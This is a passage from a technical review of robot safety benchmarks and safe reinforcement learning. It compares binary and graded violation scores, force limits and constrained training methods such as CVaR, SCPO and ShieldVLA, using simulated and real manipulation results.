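Taking the highest score treats different kinds of harm as equal when their scores match. Nudging a bystander object by 10 mm scores 1, the same as a 400 N blow. Ten violations also score no more than the worst of them. Fan and colleagues warn that a severe level does not represent the same amount of harm under every rule.

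Task success was a poor indicator of safety. Fifteen of the 18 policies on LIBERO completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes.

The two benchmarks also differ in how severe the violations are. Unsafe successes make up 25.1% of all episodes on RoboCasa-365 and 17.9% on LIBERO. About 18% of the unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365 reach the maximum severity of 1, compared with about 40% on LIBERO. RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks therefore look worse than LIBERO's tabletop tasks when all unsafe successes are counted, but better when only those of maximum severity are.

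### Where the rankings differ

The next table lists the nine policies on RoboCasa-365 from lowest to highest severity index. All figures except the index are percentages of 900 episodes.

| Policy | Successes | Unsafe successes | All unsafe episodes | Episodes above 200 N | Severity index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 42.3 | 19.8 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 0.195 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 46.9 | 38.0 | 0.222 |
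| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 49.9 | 38.2 | 0.233 |
| PRTS | 64.1 | 30.4 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 0.241 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6 | 24.6 | 49.0 | 39.2 | 0.253 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 0.255 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 42.9 | 0.268 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3 | 31.1 | 51.1 | 43.3 | 0.276 |
| π0 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 0.318 |

Fan and colleagues highlight π0, which has the fewest unsafe successes but the highest severity. Its successor, π0.5, has more unsafe successes but the lowest severity. The two measures cover different episodes, since unsafe successes exclude failed attempts. π0 failed at 67.6% of its tasks, and about 64% of those failures broke a rule, compared with 38% of its successes. Across all episodes, π0 is unsafe more often than π0.5, so the binary and graded scores rank this pair the same way.

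The two measures rank GR00T-N1.5 and π0 in opposite order. GR00T-N1.5 has more unsafe episodes (59.3% against 55.9%) but a lower severity index. This is partly because the two policies tend to break different rules. GR00T-N1.5 tilted a carried object too far in 20.9% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for π0, while π0 exceeded 200 N more often.

The rankings can be compared fairly only among policies that faced the same starting conditions. Fan and colleagues tested π0, π0.5, GR00T-N1.5 and RLDX-1 on one set of conditions and the other five policies on another, which leaves 16 pairs to compare. The share of unsafe episodes and the severity index rank only nine of these pairs in the same order, hardly better than chance. But the share of episodes above 200 N, which is also a pass/fail score, agrees with the severity index on 13 pairs. The other three pairs all include GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

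On these tasks, counting the episodes above 200 N ranks the policies almost the same way as the severity index does. Mixing force with tilt and other rules changes the ranking more than grading does. The evidence is limited because many of the policies have similar results. With 900 episodes, the 95% margin of error on a share near 50% is about 3.3 percentage points, and the five policies in the second group are all within 3.1 points of each other on unsafe episodes. The severity index also covers all the rules that apply, and Fan and colleagues do not report one for force alone.

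On LIBERO, the share of unsafe episodes and the severity index agree much better. Of the 150 pairs of policies that differ on both measures, 133 are in the same order. Some agreement is inevitable because the share of unsafe episodes is one of the two factors in the index.

One of the disagreements comes from a binary rule in the graded index, which scores any contact of the arm with itself as 1, however light. OpenVLA-7B has fewer unsafe episodes than GR00T-N1.7 (22.6% against 28.0%) but a slightly higher index (0.174 against 0.169). OpenVLA-7B's arm touched itself in 7.1% of episodes, which adds 0.071 to its index, while GR00T-N1.7's arm did so in 1.1%, which adds 0.011. Without these contributions, the indices would be about 0.10 and 0.16, and OpenVLA-7B would look clearly safer.

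### Moving the limits

The share of episodes counted as unsafe depends more on the force limit than on the policy. On RoboCasa-365, it averages 73.7% with force limits of 100 N, 50.9% at 200 N and 23.2% at 500 N. The best and worst of the nine policies differ by only 12.4 percentage points.

Rankings are less sensitive. Fan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each new ranking agreed with the original. τ is 1 if every pair of policies stays in the same order and −1 if every pair reverses. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.55 means that about 78% of pairs stay in the same order.

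| Change to the rules | Agreement, pass/fail | Agreement, severity index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force limits halved to 100 N | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Force limits raised to 500 N | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Force must stay above 200 N for two steps | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Movement limit doubled to 10 mm | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average of six moderate changes | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The average covers both changes to the force limits, the doubled movement limit and three other changes. It makes both scores look better than they are, because the torque rule never took effect and changing it made no difference. The averages are 0.71 and 0.80 if we count only the cases where a change altered at least one policy's score.

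The severity index is more stable because it changes gradually near a limit. If the limit rises from 200 N to 202 N, an episode with a peak of 201 N and no other violation goes from a failure to a pass, while the index hardly changes. The advantage is modest, though, because raising the force limits to 500 N still changed which policy had the lowest severity in two of the five task groups, compared with all five for the best pass rate.

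The two-step rule affects many episodes because most force peaks are short. It removes 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Other violations last much longer. After the robot pushes a bystander object too far, the object typically stays out of place for more than 40 control steps. A cost of 1 per violating step, as in Safety Gym, would therefore total more than 40 for a 6 mm nudge but often only 1 for a 500 N blow.

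### What the forces and limits stand for

SafeVLA-Bench takes its forces from MuJoCo, so they have the problems described earlier for short impacts. Its peak-force rule also covers contact between any two bodies, including two objects the robot isn't touching. A force sensor on a real arm would miss those contacts.

The benchmark bases its 200 N limit on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, although the simulated scenes contain no people. The severe level of 400 N takes its factor of two from the same document, which uses it to separate brief from sustained contact with a human body. Both limits apply to every object, so the benchmark cannot reflect that 150 N would break a glass or that 500 N would leave a worktop unharmed.

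Justifying a limit can be harder than measuring the quantity it limits. As a test, Fan and colleagues added a ninth rule, which limits twisting loads on the arm. The rule took 87 new lines of code, and scoring 600 recorded episodes took 1.3 seconds. They left it out of the results because they could not find a defensible source for its limit.

Some limits may also be incompatible with the task. On 26 of the 58 tasks, every policy had at least some unsafe successes, and on one, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. Either all the policies make the same avoidable error or the task can't be done within the rules. If it can't, a policy could meet a training budget of zero violations only by failing the task.

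Fan and colleagues could not use a graded score when they moved from simulation to a small trial on a real robot. The low-cost arm had no suitable force or torque sensors, so they dropped every rule about force. One of the researchers watched videos of 40 attempts and judged whether the robot had moved a bystander object or let the held one slip. The videos were enough for a yes-or-no judgment but not for a severity score. Four of the 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

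### Training on pass/fail labels

Fan and colleagues also used their pass/fail labels to improve a policy. They had π0.5 make 1,600 attempts at ten LIBERO tasks, with several attempts from each starting position. It succeeded 1,577 times, and 202 of those successes broke a rule. They formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting position, and trained the policy to favour the safe one using direct preference optimization, which has no cost budget or Lagrange multiplier.

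On 200 new starting positions, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, which ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%. The severity index fell from 0.107 to 0.060, and the success rate dropped slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Binary labels therefore lowered a graded score, but mostly by making violations rarer. The share of unsafe episodes fell by 39%, from 15.0% to 9.2%, while their average severity fell by only about 9%, from 0.71 to 0.65. Almost all the unsafe successes in the training data involved an object pushed more than 5 mm, so the experiment provides little evidence about force.

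The same study trained the policy by imitation in several ways, two of which compare binary and graded selection on a small scale. Both used the same number of safe successes, but one picked them at random and the other ranked them by how far they stayed from breaking a rule.

| Training method | Safety information used | Safe episodes | Severity index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | None | 85.0% | 0.107 |
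| Imitate random successes | None | 84.0% | 0.119 |
| Imitate random safe successes | Pass/fail | 86.0% | 0.113 |
| Imitate safe successes ranked by margin | Pass/fail and margin | 86.5% | 0.091 |
| Imitate with "good" and "bad" labels | Pass/fail and severity | 84.0% | 0.151 |
| Preference training, average of three runs | Pass/fail | 90.8% | 0.060 |

Ranking by margin changed the number of safe episodes by only one out of 200 (half a percentage point). The severity index was lower, as one would hope with a graded signal, but each method was trained only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

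The method with "good" and "bad" labels used severity directly and did worst. It scored each of the 1,600 attempts 1 for a safe success or 0 otherwise, then subtracted the attempt's severity. It labeled attempts "good" if they scored at or above the average for their starting position and "bad" otherwise, which reduced the graded score to a binary label.

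## Can training limit both how often and how hard a robot hits things?

Training can limit both how often and how hard a robot hits things, but one cost with one budget rarely limits both well. Designers can add budgets, apply a budget to the peak force or the worst episodes instead of the average total cost, or give the policy its force limit as an input. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, and only some of it involves contact force.

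### A budget for each force level

The most direct design uses several binary costs with rising force thresholds, each with its own budget. For example, each cost can be 1 the first time the force crosses its threshold in an episode and 0 otherwise, so its average total per episode is the share of episodes with a contact above that threshold.

| Threshold | Budget (share of episodes) | Clean test episodes needed for 95% confidence |
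| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 N | 10% | 29 |
| 150 N | 1% | 299 |
| 300 N | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These budgets rule out both policies. Policy M, which presses at 60 N in every episode, exceeds the 50 N budget, and policy S, which strikes at 550 N in a tenth of episodes, exceeds the other two.

Each cost has its own multiplier, and the penalty for a contact is the sum of the multipliers for all the thresholds it crosses. Suppose training produces multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 5. A 60 N contact then has a penalty of 0.1 and a 550 N contact has a penalty of 6.1, so one 550 N contact counts as much as 61 contacts at 60 N. The designer chooses how often each threshold may be crossed, and training finds a ratio that fits those limits, whereas with a single cost the designer fixes the ratio in advance.

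The budgets only loosely limit forces between the thresholds, and they don't limit how far a force can exceed the highest one. If we count any force above 300 N as 300 N, the average peak excess over 50 N is at most 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = 11.5 N. But one episode in 1,000 may contain a blow of any force above 300 N.

The highest threshold also provides the least training data. A policy that crosses 300 N in 0.1% of episodes has a 2% chance of doing so in a batch of 20. In the other 98% of batches, the 300 N cost gives the policy no signal.

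Testing has the same difficulty. If a policy crosses the threshold in a share p of episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Confirming a rate of at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a contact above 300 N, or 42 hours if each episode lasts 50 seconds. If one such contact occurs during the test, the engineer needs about 4,700 episodes in total.

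A policy that meets the budget can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the budget, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 clean episodes. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a rate of about 1 in 58,000 episodes or lower.

### Limits on averages and on single episodes

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of constraint, which differ in what they promise about a single episode:

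| Constraint | What it limits |
| --- | --- |
| Expected total cost | Average total per episode, as in a CMDP |
| Expected unsafe steps | Average number of unsafe steps per episode |
| Joint chance constraint | Share of episodes with any unsafe step |
| Expected cost at each step | Average cost at each step, taken separately |
| Certain limit on the total | Total cost of every episode |
| Certain limit on each step | Cost of every step, with one limit throughout |
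| Certain limit on each step, variable | Cost of every step, with a limit that can change |

The budgets for 50, 150 and 300 N are joint chance constraints, one for each threshold.

A limit on a graded total restricts both how hard and how often a robot hits things if it holds in every episode. Suppose the hinge cost, which counts only force above 50 N, must total no more than 75 newton-steps per episode. No contact can then exceed 125 N, and the arm can press at 60 N for at most seven steps.

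Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into a rule for each step. The algorithm starts with the whole budget, subtracts each step's cost and requires the next cost to be at most what remains. In the report's first example, the hinge costs are 0, 70, 10 and 0. With a budget of 75, 5 newton-steps remain after the 120 N contact, so the 60 N contact that follows breaks the limit because its cost is 10. The policy can take the remaining budget as an input and act more cautiously after a hard contact.

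The price is usually a lower reward, as the survey notes. Certainty may also be out of reach for a policy with random actions.

### Counting only new peaks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to limit the cost at every step. A separate constraint for each step makes the problem much harder to solve as episodes get longer, so their method, SCPO, limits the peak instead. Like MDPO, it counts only increases over the running maximum Mₜ:

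Dₜ = max(0, cₜ − Mₜ)

For excess forces of 0, 70, 10 and 0 N, the highest excess so far increases by 0, 70, 0 and 0 N. These increases add up to the peak of 70 N, while the hinge total is 80 N. SCPO also updates the policy in a similar way to CPO. Each update may change the policy only slightly, and the predicted peak includes a margin for the error that the change could cause.

A peak constraint can favour gentle contact where a hinge budget does not. Policy M's peak excess averages 10 N and policy S's averages 50 N, so only M satisfies a limit of 30 N.

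The constraint does not limit how often the arm hits the shelf, though. After a 120 N impact, the arm can keep hitting it at up to 120 N for the rest of the episode without any further cost. A designer who also wants to limit the number of impacts needs a binary cost alongside the constraint.

The increases add up to the peak only without discounting, so SCPO uses undiscounted totals for its costs.

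The peak also makes the cost critic harder to train. The critic predicts how much further the maximum will rise, which is zero once the peak has passed. If the peak comes at step 200 of 1,000, about 800 of the critic's training targets are zero. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero targets. In a test with a simulated drone, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the nonzero targets instead didn't give promising results.

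The tests of SCPO covered 14 sets of tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym, with robots that included a drone, an arm and a humanoid. All the safe methods had a cost limit of zero. SCPO reached near-zero cost in most of the reported tests without losing reward, while seven other safe methods, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, did not.

These results do not show that SCPO controls severity better. With a limit of zero, a peak constraint allows the same policies as a constraint on the total, just as a binary cost allows the same policies as a hinge cost. SCPO's advantage must therefore come from how it trains. Testing control of severity would require a positive limit, such as an average peak of 30 N above the threshold.

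In the humanoid results, the ranking of methods also depends on whether cost is measured per step or per episode. SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because the robot took longer routes around the hazards and so spent more steps in each episode.

SCPO limits only the average peak. A policy that exceeds the threshold by 500 N in one episode out of 20 has an average peak excess of 25 N, which is within a limit of 30 N. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this by limiting

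average peak + k × variance of the peak

where k sets how much the variance counts. For the policy with one severe episode in 20, the variance is 11,875 N². With k = 0.01 per newton, the total is about 144 N, well above the limit. Policy M's peak never varies, so its total stays at 10 N.

This formula also has the units problem, because k has to change if force is measured in kilonewtons. A large k can also penalize improvement. If an arm exceeds the threshold by 10 N in every episode, its total is 10. If it learns to avoid contact in half of its episodes, the average falls to 5 N but the variance rises from 0 to 25 N². With k = 0.5, the total rises to 17.5, although the arm has become safer.

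### The worst tenth of episodes

Training can target rare, severe episodes more directly by limiting their average cost, measured by the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at 10% is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

Policy M has a hinge cost of 100 in every episode. Policy S has a hinge cost of 500 in a tenth of episodes and zero in the rest. S therefore has the lower average cost, 50 compared with 100, and does better under an ordinary budget. But over the worst tenth of episodes, S averages 500 and M averages 100, so M meets a CVaR limit of 200 and S exceeds it.

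The standard formula for the CVaR of an episode's total cost X, with α as the share of episodes, is the lowest value over all z of

z + E[ max(0, X − z) ] / α

For policy M, the lowest value is 100, which comes from z = 100 because that leaves no excess. For policy S, z = 0 gives 50/0.1 = 500, and no other z gives less. The second term is a hinge cost on the episode's total, so an algorithm can assign it at the end of the episode, adjust z during training and use an ordinary multiplier. The policy needs the running total as an input because the same contact matters more when the episode's total is already high.

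A CVaR limit allows routine mild contact while restricting severe episodes. If the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most 100, then at most 1% of all episodes can have a cost of 1,000 or more. An ordinary budget would have to be 10 to give the same bound through Markov's inequality, and a budget that low would rule out policy M.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. In a batch of 20 episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes, so the estimate is noisy and most of the batch provides no direct signal about the limit. Very rare disasters can also have little effect on the average. If one episode out of 1,000 has a cost of 5,000 and the others have zero cost, the worst-tenth average is only 50.

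The total still combines frequency and severity. The designer can target severity by applying CVaR to the peak, and can also target frequency by adding a budget for the number of contacts.

### Predicting the worst moment ahead

The methods so far add up costs. Reachability methods, which come from control theory, instead predict how bad the worst future moment will be. They use a signed margin that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks the limit. For a limit of 50 N, the margin could be 50 minus the force. The table applies this to the first example:

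| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force | 20 N | 120 N | 60 N | 10 N |
| Margin | 30 | −70 | −10 | 40 |
| Worst margin from this step on | −70 | −70 | −10 | 40 |
| Hinge total from this step on | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Both forecasts show the 120 N blow at step 1. The worst margin also differs between safe situations. It is 40 if the force will stay below 10 N and 1 if it will reach 49 N, while the hinge total is 0 in both cases. But like SCPO's peak, the worst margin does not count repeated contacts.

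Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use this idea to train VLA policies. Their safety critic learns a value Q for each situation s and action a from the rule

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′) )

where ℓ is the margin, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. If γ is close to 1, Q is close to the smaller of the current margin and the predicted worst margin later.

The policy then trains only on the task reward where the critic's prediction, Q, is above a small threshold. Elsewhere, it trains only to raise Q. A multiplier based on a cost budget sets the strength of this safety training, but has no effect where Q is above the threshold.

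Tayal and Nambi estimate a margin from camera images, which do not provide one directly. For two of their navigation tasks, a vision-language model rates each frame from 0 to 1 on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a severity score. The method then calibrates the scores using a yes-or-no label for whether anything unsafe happened in each episode. The margin is graded, but mainly by apparent danger rather than force.

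The experiments compare ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, which uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Success means completing the task without any violation, and cost is the average total per episode.

| Task | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: success | ShieldVLA: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated car | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
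| Household fetching | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in all five tasks. It reduced safety cost by an average of about 47% across the tasks, less than the paper's headline figure of 57%. The arm still failed or broke a rule in more than half of its attempts.

On the car task, the researchers could also give the critic the true signed distance to the obstacles. Success rose to 38% and cost fell to 1.13. The drop in cost is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.43 across ShieldVLA's training runs. On this simple task, the estimated margin worked nearly as well as the true one.

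Another experiment replaced the graded margin with a binary one, +1 when safe and −5 in a collision, and kept the same critic and training rule:

| Task | Binary: success | Binary: cost | Graded: success | Graded: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot | 31% | 2.80 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 1.60 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 7.14 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 25% | 1.20 | 45% | 3.50 |

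The graded margin had both higher success and lower cost than the binary margin only in household navigation. With the wheeled robot and the arm, it greatly improved success but more than doubled the cost. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the binary critic switches to safety training too early, which makes the robot overcautious. This explanation fits the results for the wheeled robot and the arm but not for household fetching, where the binary margin had higher success and higher cost.

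The graded margin includes nearby obstacles and the robot's heading, while the binary one covers only collisions. Part of the difference in results may come from the graded margin's earlier warning rather than from grading itself. Neither version measures how hard the robot hit anything.

A comparison run tested how much the switching rule contributed by training the wheeled robot with the same critic but an ordinary penalty in every situation. Without the rule, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. The rule, which keeps reward and safety training apart, therefore helped mainly with the task.

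In theory, a zero or positive Q guarantees that the robot can stay safe, but a critic's learned estimate of Q can be wrong. Training the critic also requires data from close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is hard to collect when accidents are rare.

An older method changes the weight on a constraint more gradually. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. They minimized a four-legged robot's power use while requiring a minimum speed, which reverses the usual roles of objective and constraint. With one multiplier for all states, the simulated robot swung between moving too slowly and using too much power. With separate multipliers, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power.

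By contrast, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* reports that separate multipliers oscillate more. The tasks may explain the difference, because a speed requirement applies in much the same way throughout a walk, while the right penalty near a shelf can change within a few centimetres. Bohez and colleagues also rescaled the combined objective to keep it bounded, which may have steadied training.

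### Graded training with a pass/fail test

A simpler design trains the policy on a graded cost and then accepts or rejects it based on a binary cost. Severe contacts then provide a useful training signal, and the customer still gets a limit on how often violations occur.

He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, do something similar with a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a tilted hole. One of their penalties is a squared hinge that starts at 90% of the force limit:

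( max(0, F − 0.9 F_max) / F_max )²

For a limit of 7 N, the penalty is 0 up to 6.3 N, 0.01 at 7 N and 0.04 at 7.7 N. Starting the penalty below the limit matters because a squared hinge that began at 7 N would be almost flat just above it. Training would then do little to reduce a force of 7.01 N, even though an attempt at that force would fail the test.

An attempt passed only if the arm inserted the peg and the force along the hole never exceeded the limit. The arm inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts, but only 85.8% passed, so in about one attempt in nine it inserted the peg but exceeded the force limit. The penalty weights were fixed rather than adjusted by a multiplier to reach a target pass rate.

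The graded cost and the binary test can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy reaches 51 N for one step in every episode, and another reaches 150 N for one step in 1% of episodes. With a 50 N limit, both have an average hinge cost of 1 per episode. A test that allows violations in 1% of episodes rejects the first policy and accepts the second. Testing at several force levels would show that the second policy hits harder.

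Training cannot correct a failed test by itself, because the multiplier responds only to the graded cost. If the policy is within the graded budget but has too many slight violations, the designer has to lower the budget or the threshold and train again. Conversely, a designer who looked only at the training cost would have rejected AutoCost's policies, although they met the actual requirement.

Testing many versions of a policy can also make the chosen one look safer than it is. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each on 100 new episodes. Each version has a 37% chance of finishing without a violation, so at least one almost certainly will. The designer then needs fresh episodes to check the chosen version. To avoid this problem, He and Deng evaluated only the final version from each training run, on episodes they had not used before.

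### Giving the policy its force limit

All these designs fix the limit before training, but a robot may need to handle a wine glass more gently than a steel pan. One solution is to vary the limit during training and include it in the policy's input.

Bohez and colleagues did this with their walking robot's target speed. One policy learned to follow targets from 0 to 0.5 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, just outside that range, it fell slightly short of the target, and its power penalty was more than double the penalty at 0.5 m/s.

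He and Deng did the same with force limits between 6.5 and 9 N. Their policy corrects the arm's position and sets how strongly the controller pulls the arm towards its target (the gain) and how fast the peg advances. The controller keeps the gain within an allowed range regardless of the policy's output. Nothing enforces the force limit in this way, so the policy has to learn to stay within it.

Overall pass rates provide little evidence about whether the policy uses the force limit. The policy passed 85.8% of attempts, compared with 82.4% for a version without the limit in its input, and the difference was not statistically significant. A third version, which received the allowed gain range but not the force limit, passed 89.3%.

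The policy's response to the force limit is clearer in its commands. Across 11 limits, the requested advance rate rose by 0.282 per newton on a scale from −1 to 1. Over the full range of limits, this speeds up the planned insertion by about 35% of its normal rate. A version without the limit as an input showed almost no change. The response mattered most at the strictest limit, 6.5 N, where the policy passed 36.9% of attempts and the version without the input passed 3.1%.

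The reward partly specified this response, because it included a target advance rate that rises with the force limit. That term alone raises the target by 0.6 per newton, about twice the measured response. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to follow a force limit when the reward specifies how to react, but not that a force penalty alone would have produced the same behaviour.

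The policy also worked at limits slightly above its training range, passing more than 98% of attempts between 9.25 and 10 N. With a 5.5 N limit it passed none, even though it advanced more slowly and usually inserted the peg. With higher friction than in training, the pass rate fell to 14.9%. An operator can enter a stricter limit, but the task may not be possible within it.

A controller can instead cap the force directly. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *SHaRe-RL* on a real arm that learned to insert industrial connectors. Their controller allows commands of up to 30 N in free space and lowers the cap as the measured contact force rises. In 20 tests, they commanded the arm to push against a rigid stop with 20 N, and the force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after an average of 0.3 seconds.

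A cap like this limits how hard the arm can keep pushing, whatever the policy has learned. A binary cost can then limit how often the arm makes contact. The cap is less effective against a sudden impact, because most of the impact may be over before the force settles.
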